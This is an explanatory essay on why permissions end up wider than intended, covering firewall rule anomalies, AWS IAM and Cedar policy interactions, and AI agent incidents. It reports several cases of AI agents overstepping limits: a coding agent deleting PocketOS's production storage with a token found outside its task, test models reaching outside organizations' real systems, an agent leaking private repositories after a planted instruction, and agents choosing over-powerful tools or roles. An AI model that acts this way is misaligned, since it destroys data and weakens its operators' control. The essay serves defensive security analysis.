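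By that account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate testing environment, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using a Railway token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed the deletion of production storage. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

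The backups appeared to be gone as well. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that by April 30, both Crane and Railway said the data was back.

The two sides disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Cyber Security News reports that every token of this kind gave full power over Railway's programming interface (API), with no way to narrow it. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which lists four levels of access. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can cover a single environment. The fourth level, OAuth, gives outside apps specific permissions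 to act on a user's behalf. PocketOS's token had the widest scope. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice of scope obvious.

Railway did offer narrower tokens, but the workspace and project levels limit where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing production domains has to work in production, where it could presumably delete storage too. A project token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but PocketOS could not have used it to express the rule it needed, that the token may only manage domains. Of the four levels, only OAuth offered permissions of that sort, and Railway built it for a different purpose.

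PocketOS also had a rule that nothing enforced. The agent's instructions prohibited running destructive commands without the user's approval, but Railway's API carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. An explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of why the model acted as it did, but it suggests that the model had the rule available.

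Railway had a similar gap. Abdelwahab describes a company philosophy that users should be able to undo every action. Railway's dashboard followed it by delaying deletions for 48 hours, but the API deleted the same storage immediately.

A policy gateway would not have helped unless PocketOS had also blocked the agent's direct access to Railway. AWS's gateway checks only the tool traffic that passes through it, and this agent sent its command straight to Railway. One of Railway's remedies has the same weakness. Abdelwahab recommends a connection designed for agents, with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and concludes that an agent then cannot "go rogue". That is true only if the agent has no other way in, and an agent that can run commands on a developer's computer may still find an old token there.

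Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups. In November 2026 it also let workspace administrators see and revoke every workspace token, which previously only the token's creator could do, according to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026). These changes make a mistaken deletion reversible and a forgotten token easier to find. Neither change lets a customer create an ordinary token that can only manage domains. The delay is a reasonable fallback for deletions, but it would not stop someone from using a token to copy private data.

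### "No internet access"

The unenforced rule at PocketOS was an instruction, but in a case that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, the prompt presented the limit as a fact. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of how well its Claude models can hack. A model had to find hidden information on another machine in a made-up network. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, and neither company knew they had it.

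Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online. It found three incidents in which a model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems. The incidents spanned six runs, four of which affected the same organization, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open.

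The prompt's false statement that the models were offline probably made matters worse, because it led them to mostly take the real systems for part of the exercise. Only one of the three models stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope. That may be right, but a better prompt would still have left the connection open.

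The low rate, six runs in 141,006 or about one in 23,500, may help explain why the problem went unnoticed for months. A missing barrier gives the same results as a working one until a model tries to cross it. The two affected organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against drawing too narrow a lesson from that. It argues that, whatever the cause, a company that uses agents needs to know whether they could do real harm if an assumed boundary turned out to be wrong, and whether anyone would find out in time. The models' behaviour mattered, since two of the three did not stop. But the gap between the rule and the network setting existed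 before any model acted, and could be found without interpreting "no internet access".

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It now plans more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on outside vendors. It also acknowledges that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A basic version of that check is to try to open an outside web page from the test machine and confirm that the connection fails. PocketOS could have run a similar check by creating an empty storage volume and trying to delete it with the domain token.

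## Rules that are sound singly and wrong together

A company can state a rule clearly, express it in a formal policy and apply it at a working enforcement point, and the rule can still fail because of other rules. This is an interaction error, in which each rule matches what somebody intended but the set as a whole allows or blocks something nobody chose. Reviewers who read the rules one at a time will probably miss the error because each rule looks reasonable by itself.

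Most measurements of such errors come from firewalls, which applied formal policies to network traffic long before companies had AI agents. A firewall examines each packet, a small unit of traffic, and either lets it through or drops it.

### The first matching rule decides

A typical firewall compares a packet with its rules from top to bottom and stops at the first rule that matches in every field, as Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005) describe in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*. If no rule matches, the firewall applies a default action, which is usually to deny the packet.

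Suppose a company runs its AI agents on one machine in the office network. Its payroll server has a database and also a web page for looking up salaries. The firewall between the office and the servers has five rules:

| Rule | Action | From | To | Traffic | What the author wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | allow | HR computers | payroll server | database | HR can run the payroll |
| 2 | allow | office network | anywhere | web | Staff and agents can browse the internet |
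| 3 | deny | agent machine | payroll server | web | Agents can't look up salaries |
| 4 | allow | office network | mail server | email | Everyone can send email |
| 5 | deny | anywhere | anywhere | any | Nothing else gets through |

An agent requests the salary page. Rule 1 doesn't match, because the agent machine is not an HR computer. Rule 2 matches, because the agent machine is on the office network and "anywhere" includes the payroll server. The firewall allows the request without checking rule 3. Rule 3 can never apply, because rule 2 matches every packet that rule 3 describes.

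Whoever wrote rule 2 was thinking of the internet, but the rule also opens the salary page to every computer in the office. Moving rule 3 above rule 2 would keep the agents out but leave the page open to everyone else. Changing "anywhere" in rule 2 to "the internet" would fix both problems.

Adding or deleting a rule in such a set is difficult because the rule's effect depends on its position, according to *Firewalls*, Karlstad University's account of research by Artem Voronkov. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) analysed several real firewalls and found that a serious mistake in one, a script of about 50 rules available online, prevented later rules from ever applying.

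### Five kinds of anomaly

Al-Shaer and colleagues worked out every way two firewall rules can overlap and named the cases that cause problems. The examples here use the five rules above where possible.

| Anomaly | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | An earlier rule with the opposite action matches everything the later rule matches | Rule 2 shadows rule 3 |
| Generalization | A later rule with the opposite action matches everything an earlier rule matches, and more | Rule 5 generalizes rule 4 |
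| Correlation | Two rules with opposite actions overlap, and each also covers traffic the other doesn't | "Deny the agent machine all web traffic" and "allow everyone to reach the public web server" |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule changes nothing, because another rule has the same effect | Rule 3, once rule 2 covers only the internet |
| Irrelevance | The rule covers traffic that never passes through this firewall | A rule about two computers on the same side of it |

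They class shadowing as a critical error, but generalization and correlation only as warnings. Generalization is how people normally write exceptions, with a narrow rule first and a broad one after it. Rule 5 generalizes rules 1, 2 and 4, as its author intended. An anomaly is therefore a reason to check with the author, who may find that nothing is wrong.

The definitions compare rules in pairs, but several rules together can hide another, as Bhatt, Okita and Rao (2008) point out in *Fast, Cheap, and In Control*. If one rule lets half the office reach a server and a second rule lets the other half reach it, a later rule that denies access to the whole office never applies, although neither earlier rule covers it alone.

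Anomalies also arise between firewalls, even when each firewall's own rule set has none. One firewall may block traffic that another further along the path would accept, or let through traffic that the next one drops. An agent's request can face similar layers when it passes through a gateway and then the permission system of the tool behind it.

To see how often people make these mistakes, Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write rules for a given security policy. One exercise involved a single firewall and took about 40 rules on average. The other involved three firewalls and about 90 rules. A program then counted the anomalies as a share of all rules:

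| Administrator's experience | One firewall | Three firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | about 8% | about 18% |
| Intermediate | about 13% | about 26% |
| Beginner | about 27% | about 39% |

The study had too few participants for the exact percentages to mean much. They also overstate the danger, because redundant rules were common at every level of experience and don't change what gets through. *Applying static code analysis to firewall policies for the purpose of anomaly detection* (2011) cites an estimate that 15% of the rules in real policies might be redundant. But even with a written policy in front of them and no old rules to work around, the experts made more than twice as many anomalies per rule when the policy covered three firewalls.

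### When permissions add up

Cedar and AWS IAM avoid the order problem because the order of their policies has no effect. If someone rewrites the five firewall rules as permits and forbids, rule 3 now keeps agents off the salary page wherever it appears in the list. Rule 2 still opens that page to the rest of the office, because "anywhere" is as broad as before. Rule 5, as the firewall's last rule, caught only what the others missed, but as an explicit forbid it overrides every permit and blocks all traffic, including HR's access to payroll. The author has to delete it and rely on default deny.

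The more common danger in IAM is that permissions from separate policies add up. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that, within one account, an allow attached to either the identity or the resource is normally enough. The policies of every group a user belongs to also apply. An agent's permissions may therefore depend on several policies that different teams wrote for different purposes.

Here is a small case. A purchasing team lets an agent keep the supplier list up to date. Three months later, the finance team lets the same agent pay small invoices, but only from suppliers on the list:

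```
// Purchasing, in March
permit (
  principal in Role::"purchasing-assistant",
  action == Action::"add_supplier",
  resource
);

// Finance, in June
permit (
  principal in Role::"invoice-assistant",
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource
)
when { resource.supplierOnList && resource.amount <= 1000 };
```

Suppose the agent reads an email with a planted instruction to pay $900 to a company that does not exist. The outcome depends on which roles the agent holds:

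| Agent's roles | Add the fake supplier | Pay its $900 invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing only | allow | deny (no permit matches) |
| Invoices only | deny (no permit matches) | deny (supplier not on the list) |
| Both | allow | allow |

Permission to edit the supplier list and permission to pay invoices were each harmless as long as nobody held both. Finance trusted the list as a safeguard, which was reasonable until the agent that paid the invoices could also edit the list. The policy engine handled each individual request correctly.

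Separation of duties would forbid this combination. The company can enforce it by adding a policy that forbids anyone in the purchasing role from paying invoices. Unlike a rule about sequences, this policy needs only facts available in the current request. It is stricter than necessary, since it also stops the agent from paying suppliers that a person added. The harder part is knowing that the policy is needed, because each team may be unaware of the other's grant.

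Combining permissions by addition also makes them hard to revoke. If two documents each allow an agent to delete files and an administrator removes one of the permits, the agent can still delete files. A redundant permit in IAM can therefore defeat an attempt to revoke access without the administrator noticing, whereas a redundant firewall rule is mostly clutter.

### A ceiling with a gap in it

AWS offers ways to cap the total access that separate grants give. One is a permissions boundary, a policy that sets the most a user or role may do. An action goes ahead only if both the boundary and the user's or role's own policies allow it, which AWS describes as an intersection. Organization-wide caps work in much the same way.

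The boundary has an exception within a single account. According to AWS (2025), a resource's own policy can directly grant a user, or a role session (one temporary use of a role), permission for an action that the boundary doesn't list. If the policy names the role instead of the session, the boundary applies.

For example, a security team might give an agent's role a boundary that lists only reading from storage. The team that owns one storage folder then allows the agent's current session to delete files there. The deletion goes through, although the security team believed the boundary limited the agent to reading. An explicit deny on deletion would have stopped it. Leaving an action off a list often has the same effect as forbidding it, so people may treat the two as equivalent until another policy allows the omitted action.

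### Wool's surveys of corporate firewalls

Companies keep their firewall rules confidential, so researchers can rarely count the mistakes in them, but Avishai Wool, an engineering professor at Tel Aviv University, has done so twice.

*A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined 37 rule sets from Check Point firewalls. The rule sets came from telecommunications, finance, energy, healthcare and other fields, and had between 5 and 2,671 rules. Wool checked each for 12 errors, such as letting any kind of traffic in from outside or allowing people to manage the firewall over an unencrypted connection.

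Nine of the 12 errors each appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls had both of the errors just mentioned. Only one firewall had just a single error, and Wool concluded that unsophisticated attackers, or even automatic worms, could easily have got past all the others.

In *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2010) repeated the exercise with 84 newer rule sets, 30 of them from Cisco PIX firewalls. This time the list had 36 errors that could occur in any vendor's product. More than 80% of the firewalls let over 256 internal addresses send email directly to the outside. More than 60% had a rule allowing some source to send any traffic to any destination, and 42% let in Microsoft file-sharing services that worms often exploited.

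| | 2004 survey | 2010 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sets | 37 Check Point | 54 Check Point, 30 Cisco PIX |
| Collected | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
| Came from | Organizations that paid for an outside audit | Companies that used AlgoSec's Firewall Analyzer |
| Error types | 12 | 36 |
| Complexity measure | RC = rules + objects + *i*(*i* − 1)/2 | Check Point: FC = rules × *i* + objects. Cisco: FC = lines − 50 |
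| Fitted number of errors | ln(RC) + 1.5 | 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10 |
| Effect of newer software | Average fell from 9.63 errors to 7.17 | None of significance |

In the formulas, *i* is the number of interfaces, the network connections on the firewall, and an object is a named address or group of addresses that rules can refer to. The term *i*(*i* − 1)/2 counts the pairs of networks that traffic can pass between. Wool later decided that this term gave interfaces too little weight. Going from 3 interfaces to 12 adds only 63 points, which is negligible on a firewall with thousands of objects. The newer formula therefore multiplies the number of rules by the number of interfaces. For Cisco, the 50 subtracted lines are standard text in every configuration file.

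In the second survey, the median numbers of rules, objects and interfaces were 79, 572 and 4. A Check Point firewall with those numbers has a complexity of 79 × 4 + 572 = 888, for which the formula gives about 14 errors out of a possible 36. At a complexity of 10,000, it gives 22. In the first survey, every firewall with three errors or fewer had a complexity below 100, but two other firewalls below 100 had at least six errors.

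The two surveys disagree about whether newer software reduces errors because the first included errors that came from default settings. Check Point's version 4.1 switched off several risky settings by default and added a wizard that wrote some protective rules. Wool had hoped this would remove five errors per firewall, but the average fell by only about two and a half. He thought this was probably because companies upgrading an old rule set kept their old settings. The second survey counted only errors in rules that people wrote themselves, and for those, newer software made no significant difference with either vendor.

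Cisco's firewalls had a median of 6 errors, compared with 14 for Check Point's. In *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, the technical report behind the 2010 article, Wool suggests that administrators wrote less on Cisco's product because it was harder to use. The large Cisco configurations were about as bad as the worst Check Point ones, but there were only five of them.

### How far to trust the surveys

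Neither sample was random. Organizations in the first survey had paid for an audit, and those in the second had bought analysis software, in some cases apparently because they felt they could no longer manage their rules without it. The percentages therefore probably overstate how bad the average firewall was. This bias is less of a problem for the link between complexity and errors. If companies sought help because their rules were either very long or very bad, the sample would contain few short, tidy rule sets, which would tend to weaken the link.

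Wool also had a commercial interest. He co-founded AlgoSec, which sells the Firewall Analyzer, and was its chief technical officer. Both articles disclose this. In *How to Determine Your Firewall Rule Set Complexity*, a version for the trade press, he describes the sources as companies using "a leading firewall analyzer". Confidentiality agreements covered the second set of data, so outsiders cannot simply rerun the count. But the error definitions are public, and researchers with no stake in AlgoSec have since found similar problems elsewhere.

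A more basic limitation is that Wool didn't know what any of the companies intended. He counted departures from general guidelines, as an outside auditor would. The technical report acknowledges that widespread outgoing email, the most frequent error in the second survey, may be appropriate at a small company. A firewall could also pass all 36 checks and still admit a contractor the company meant to keep out. The surveys therefore measure bad practice, which only partly overlaps with excess permission.

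Most of the errors also didn't come from interactions between rules. One bad rule is enough to let in an insecure service. A few errors did depend on combinations, such as a rule allowing all ports (numbered channels for different services) preceded by a handful of denials that barely narrowed it. Wool counted each kind of error once, however many rules were at fault. Longer rule sets would contain more kinds even if rules never interacted, because they have more chances to include each one.

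This weakens his advice to add a small dedicated firewall for a new network instead of extending the main one. The second formula gives 22 kinds of error for one firewall with a complexity of 10,000, and 14 for each of ten firewalls with a complexity of 1,000. Splitting the rules may still be wise, because a mistake then exposes one network instead of ten, but the formula doesn't show that the company would make fewer mistakes overall.

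### Evidence from other firewalls

Bhatt and colleagues at Hewlett-Packard measured how rules interacted in more than 50 configurations from 34 Check Point firewalls in everyday use. As rule sets grew, so did the number of rules that interfered with one another, including pairs in which one rule allowed what the other denied. They found hints that in a large enough set the interfering rules would outnumber the rest. They chose not to judge whether any policy was correct, so their results don't show whether the overlaps were mistakes.

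One of their cases shows how hard it is to see the rules' combined effect. Support staff copied about 350 rules by hand from an old firewall to its replacement, and a senior engineer was to check the copy. The totals looked right, since the old firewall had 353 active rules and the new one had 354, including one extra that it needed. But six of the old firewall's rules denied traffic, compared with twelve of the new one's. Staff had also left out some rules, put others in the wrong order and given some the wrong action.

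Ranathunga, Roughan and colleagues (2016), in *Case Studies of SCADA Firewall Configurations and the Implications for Best Practices*, studied firewalls protecting industrial control systems, such as those that run power stations and water supplies. They found the same kinds of mistake that Wool had, despite the higher stakes. Some came from rules that nobody had written. On certain Cisco firewalls, an administrator gives each interface a level of trust. If the administrator attaches no rule list to an interface, the firewall automatically allows some traffic from more trusted networks to less trusted ones. People who assumed that the firewall blocked everything not explicitly allowed had therefore opened services unintentionally.

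A sound rule can also be applied in the wrong place. *The Mathematical Foundations for Mapping Policies to Network Devices (Technical Report)* (2016) examined seven industrial cases and found an average of 10 rules per case on the wrong firewall, 8 on the wrong interface and 15 applied to traffic in the wrong direction. The equivalent for an agent would be a sound refund policy attached to the wrong gateway or role.

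It remains unclear which aspect of complexity causes errors. Wool built his formulas from intuition and what was easy to count. Chen, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *Towards Quantification of Firewall Policy Complexity*, propose that people find a policy harder when it has more rules, more conflicts or less modular structure, and treat each as a hypothesis to test with users. This matters because a company that can't reduce the number of its rules might still be able to organize them better.

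### What operators say went wrong

People who run these systems tend to give less technical explanations. Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, interviewed six system operators and then surveyed 221, mostly in Europe. About 77% admitted to a misconfiguration that affected security. When the survey listed specific mistakes, the figure rose to 89%. Faulty firewall settings were among the three mistakes operators most often admitted to making. Only 31% said that one of their own misconfigurations had led to a security incident, so most such mistakes may cause no incident and perhaps go unnoticed.

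Operators attributed the misconfigurations they had encountered to lack of knowledge (79%) and lack of experience (76%). They also cited organizational causes, including one person having sole responsibility (77%) and weak quality assurance (73%). The most common system-related cause was leaving default settings in place.

Soon after leaving school, a network engineer misconfigured a firewall and exposed many internal hospital systems. The engineer blamed inexperience, too little training and a "figure it out yourself" manager. After the incident, the team adopted a clear naming standard for its firewall rules.

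The volunteers came from active professional communities and reported on themselves, so the survey can't establish what caused the mistakes. Still, it complicates Wool's conclusion that complex rule sets are too much for their administrators. A long rule set is harder to manage for someone who works alone, without training or anyone to check the rules. Al-Shaer and colleagues add that, in a large company, different administrators may write hundreds of rules at different times. One person may then be responsible for rules whose purposes only former colleagues knew.

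### From packets to agents

Wool's percentages are weak evidence about agent policies, because they describe network services of twenty years ago, and a policy engine like AWS's denies by default and ignores rule order. The finding about software versions applies better to agents. Default deny protects a company that forgets to write a permit, but not one whose permit covers more than its author realized. Shadowing could also occur in any agent tool that applies its allow rules in order. Ordinary firewalls still control what the machine running an agent can reach.

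Larger Cedar policies probably also contain more errors, though nobody should apply the formulas to them. Wool's explanation for Cisco's better scores also suggests that if software makes policies easier to write, for example by drafting them from plain English, companies may write more of them and have more overlaps to understand.

Additive grants are more dangerous when given to agents than to employees. A clerk who could both add suppliers and pay invoices might never notice the opportunity for fraud, and would have to decide to commit it. An agent might combine the two permissions because of a planted instruction, or because doing so completes its task. At PocketOS, the coding agent ran into a credential problem and then found a token meant for other work. A company that checks whether each permission is reasonable for the task will miss such combinations. It has to consider what the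 agent could do with all of its permissions at once, which automated analysis can partly determine.

Wool advises keeping rule sets small. The equivalent here is to give purchasing and payment to separate agents with separate identities. That would stop the fake supplier in the example only if the purchasing agent could not get the payment agent to act for it. If the payment agent accepts any supplier on the list and any invoice the purchasing agent forwards, the two agents together can still pay the fake supplier.

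## Why permissions end up wider than intended

A single badly written grant can give an agent access that nobody intended. Such mistakes make policies too wide more often than too narrow. The usual explanation is that people complain when access is too narrow but not when it is too wide.

### Who complains about a permission

The argument has four premises:

1. A missing permission stops somebody's work, so somebody reports it.
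2. An excess permission stops nothing, so nobody reports it.
3. An administrator can end a complaint by granting too much just as well as by granting the right amount.
4. Nothing else removes permissions as fast as complaints add them.

Suppose a company sets up a refund agent that lacks two permissions it needs and has two it doesn't. Within a week, staff report that the agent can't look up orders or issue store credit, and an administrator adds both permissions. Nobody reports the two unnecessary permissions, so the agent keeps them, along with anything else the administrator added while fixing the problem.

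Shen, Shan and Zhou observe in *Multiview* that users generally contact an administrator only when a system denies them access, and rarely notice or complain about excess access. Their paper *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (2023) adds that an excess permission can go unnoticed for months, until an attacker uses it.

Missing permissions can also go unreported. When the operating system denied the Cherokee web server access to a configuration directory, the server recorded nothing. An agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to proceed, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token meant for other work. Employees are therefore more likely than software to report a refusal.

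An example from Shen and colleagues shows why a complaint doesn't lead reliably to the right fix. Alice, a graduate student working as a volunteer, needs to read the 2021 applications on a web server, but only staff can open the applications folder. The administrator has at least three ways to help her:

| Fix | Can Alice do her work? | What else can she open? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new rule for the 2021 folder | yes | nothing |
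| Let her into the whole applications folder | yes | every other year's applications |
| Add her to the staff group | yes | whatever staff can open |

Alice will be equally satisfied with all three. The narrow fix takes slightly more work, because the administrator has to write a separate configuration block for one folder.

The premise that organizations remove permissions more slowly than they add them in response to complaints is the weakest, since they can review access and buy software that finds unused grants. But whoever removes a permission risks stopping work and drawing complaints if it turns out to be necessary, and nobody notices the improvement if the permission was excess.

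### How administrators fix a refusal

In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, Xu and colleagues (2017) studied cases that administrators had discussed on online forums and mailing lists. In each case, a system had denied access to someone who should have had it. According to Shen and colleagues, the fix granted too much access in 38.1% of the cases.

Xu and colleagues traced many of these mistakes to trial and error. Administrators changed one setting after another until the refusal stopped, often because the system had given them too little information to work out what was causing it. Logs matter because administrators have few other sources of information. Shen and colleagues quote figures from the same study showing that 87% of administrators checked the logs and only 1.6% looked at the source code.

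In one case, a user couldn't download a video from a file server, and the log recorded only "Permission denied". The administrator opened the file to every account on the machine, then changed its owner, then let every user log in. The download still failed because a separate server setting blocked files whose names matched a pattern. Unless the administrator reversed them, these changes left the server more open than before.

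Shen and colleagues studied the messages that five widely used server programs log when they refuse access. Depending on the program, between 14% and 65% of the places in the code that refuse access had no log message under normal settings. Many of the other messages left out who had asked, what they had tried to do, or which file or table was involved. When PostgreSQL, a database, denies permission for a table, its message doesn't include the user's role or which of the database's 12 kinds of privilege the user lacks. An administrator who doesn't know which privilege is missing has an obvious reason to grant all 12.

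Online advice can make this worse. On one forum, the top-voted answer to a problem with the Apache web server refusing access was to turn off its access control completely.

Two experiments suggest that better information prevents most of these mistakes. In the first, Shen and colleagues gave 32 administrators real access problems, some with the original log messages and some with improved ones. They made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages, and they worked much faster with the improved ones. The second tested Multiview, a program that lists several possible fixes and shows what other access each would allow. Among 20 professionals and graduate students working on five problems, the share of insecure fixes fell from 44% to 2%. Shen and colleagues report that the one participant who still made an insecure fix had followed his intuition and ignored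 the list of effects.

These results suggest that much of the problem was that administrators couldn't tell what the narrow fix was. If they had granted too much access only because nobody would complain, a clearer log message would have made little difference. This counts against reading the asymmetry argument as purely about motivation.

Routine fixes may be safer than the 38.1% suggests, because people post on forums when they are stuck. The test results also call for caution, because the researchers had built the tools themselves and the participants were under no pressure from colleagues waiting for access. Shen and colleagues mention time pressure as one reason administrators settle for a quick workaround, and a better message removes only part of that pressure.

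### Permissions granted and permissions needed

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, measured excess permissions in 789 open-source applications written for AWS Lambda. With Lambda, a "serverless" service, developers upload small functions and AWS runs them on demand. The researchers' program found the calls to AWS services in each application's source code, worked out which permissions those calls need, and compared these permissions with the ones in the application's policy.

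On average, the applications had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Only 47.7% of them had more than they needed, and much of the difference came from wildcards, asterisks that stand for every matching action. For example, the entry `s3:*` grants all 106 actions on Amazon's file storage service, S3. An asterisk alone grants every action on every AWS service. Applications with wildcards had an average ratio of excess 274 times as high as the others.

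Access also widened when functions shared a policy. In one task-management application, five functions shared a policy with six permissions, including reading, updating and deleting records, although each function needed only one. The function that listed tasks could therefore also delete them, as could anyone who took control of it.

Nearly a fifth of the applications (18.8%) had unnecessary permissions that could help an attacker gain further access. A count of excess permissions doesn't distinguish these from less dangerous ones, such as permission to read a public file.

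The applications came from public GitHub projects with at least ten stars, and all used the same deployment tool. Private company systems could be better or worse. Any call the program missed in the code would also make a necessary permission look excessive.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta think developers use wildcards to get an application running quickly. If so, complaints aren't the only cause of wide permissions, because the policy is too wide before anyone has reported a refusal. More than half of the applications had no excess permissions, which is evidence that wide permissions are avoidable, at least in small programs whose needs someone can work out from the code.

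Other counts are higher but harder to interpret. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an academic study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs such as building and testing code) had more access than they needed. It also cites a Microsoft finding that the identities Microsoft analysed across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. Microsoft published that figure in a 2023 post about new features of its access-management products, so it had an interest in reporting a low number.

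How often a permission is used is also a poor measure of whether it is needed. A company may go years without restoring a backup and still be right to keep the permission to do so. The comparison with source code is therefore better evidence of excess permissions than a count of the permissions people used.

### What a firewall's role could read at Capital One

In 2019, an intruder copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from Capital One, a US bank. The Department of Justice attributed the intrusion to "a misconfigured web application firewall that enabled access to the data" (quoted in CircleID, 2019). A web application firewall filters the requests that reach a website.

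In a criminal complaint filed on July 29 (Kannan, 2019, *Criminal Complaint in Capital One Hacking Case*), the FBI alleged that the intruder used a single command to obtain the credential of an account with "WAF-Role" (for "web application firewall") in its name. According to the complaint, the credential "enabled access to certain of Capital One's folders" in cloud storage (quoted in Cayosoft's *FBI charges former AWS engineer in Capital One breach*). Securosis' *What We Know about the Capital One Data Breach* concludes that the role could list the bank's storage folders and read at least some of them. Those folders included data from credit card applications.

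A firewall might need to store its own logs, but it is hard to see why it would need to read credit card applications. According to the complaint, as reported in CRN's *10 Things To Know About The Ex-AWS Worker*, one of the files the intruder copied on March 22 had not been opened at any other time in 2019, so the firewall had evidently done its work that year without it.

The intruder obtained the credential through a flaw in the firewall, and the role's scope determined what the intruder could access with it. If the role had been limited to the firewall's own logs, the same break-in would have exposed far less.

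Capital One learned of the theft on July 17, nearly four months after the copying, when a GitHub user who had seen a post about it alerted the bank. The firewall's normal operation would never have revealed the excess permission, because the firewall filters web traffic equally well with or without it.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, AWS suffered an interruption that involved Kiro, its own AI coding agent. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it, and Amazon published a rebuttal. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* sets out both accounts. They differ on several points:

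| Question | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What role did AI play? | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | AI tools were involved by coincidence |
| How long did it last? | 13 hours | It was "brief" |
| What went wrong? | Engineers let the agent make changes without a second person's approval | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Was there a second outage? | Yes, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer | Not at AWS |

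Both sides agree that a service went down and that engineers were using an AI tool. Amazon identifies the service as AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, and says the interruption affected one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon doesn't say in its rebuttal whether Kiro deleted anything. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second outage took place elsewhere in Amazon.

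Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", but misconfigured access controls are one way permissions become too wide. Amazon sells access-control software, yet by its own account one of its engineers had a role that was wider than expected, and the company discovered this when something broke.

Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. A person using the same role could have deleted the environment, but an engineer can have such a role for years without doing so. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Two safeguards could still have stopped the change. Amazon says Kiro requests authorization by default, so somebody presumably either approved the action or had changed that setting. The Financial Times reported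 that engineers would normally also have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

### When an agent inherits an engineer's permissions

An engineer's permissions have to cover a whole job, including emergencies. An agent that inherits them gets all that access for a task that may need almost none of it. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in every repository its user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools.

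Organizations have tolerated excess permissions partly because people leave most of their access unused, as Parkinson and colleagues observe. An agent, however, may use spare access because it helps finish a task. In a study they cite, researchers gave 11 AI agents a choice between more and less powerful tools across 544 scenarios. Six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

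An outsider may also be able to direct the agent. In another example from Parkinson and colleagues, an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The user rightly had permission to read those repositories. The problem arose from giving the same permission to a program that also reads strangers' text.

A token that could only read the one public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next request might be to fix a bug, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that might involve a different repository. A fixed set of permissions wide enough for all of these tasks will be wider than any one of them needs. Giving the agent its own identity lets a company set the agent's permissions separately from the engineer's, but the company still has to decide how wide to make them.

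Agents can also create excess permissions for others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check blocked it. Administrators make the same mistake when they add Alice to the staff group. The wider role would have let the person see the bills, so they would have had no reason to complain.

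### Allow rules in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can prompt the user for permission before running a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). A user who tires of these prompts can write an allow rule. That user is then both the person who complains about a refusal and the administrator who fixes it, and usually makes the change in a few seconds without anyone else reviewing it.

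Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which it considers "essentially equivalent in practice". If those percentages refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote an allow rule wrote a very broad one. If they refer only to users with allow rules, about 24% of all active users had a very broad one. Either way, the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

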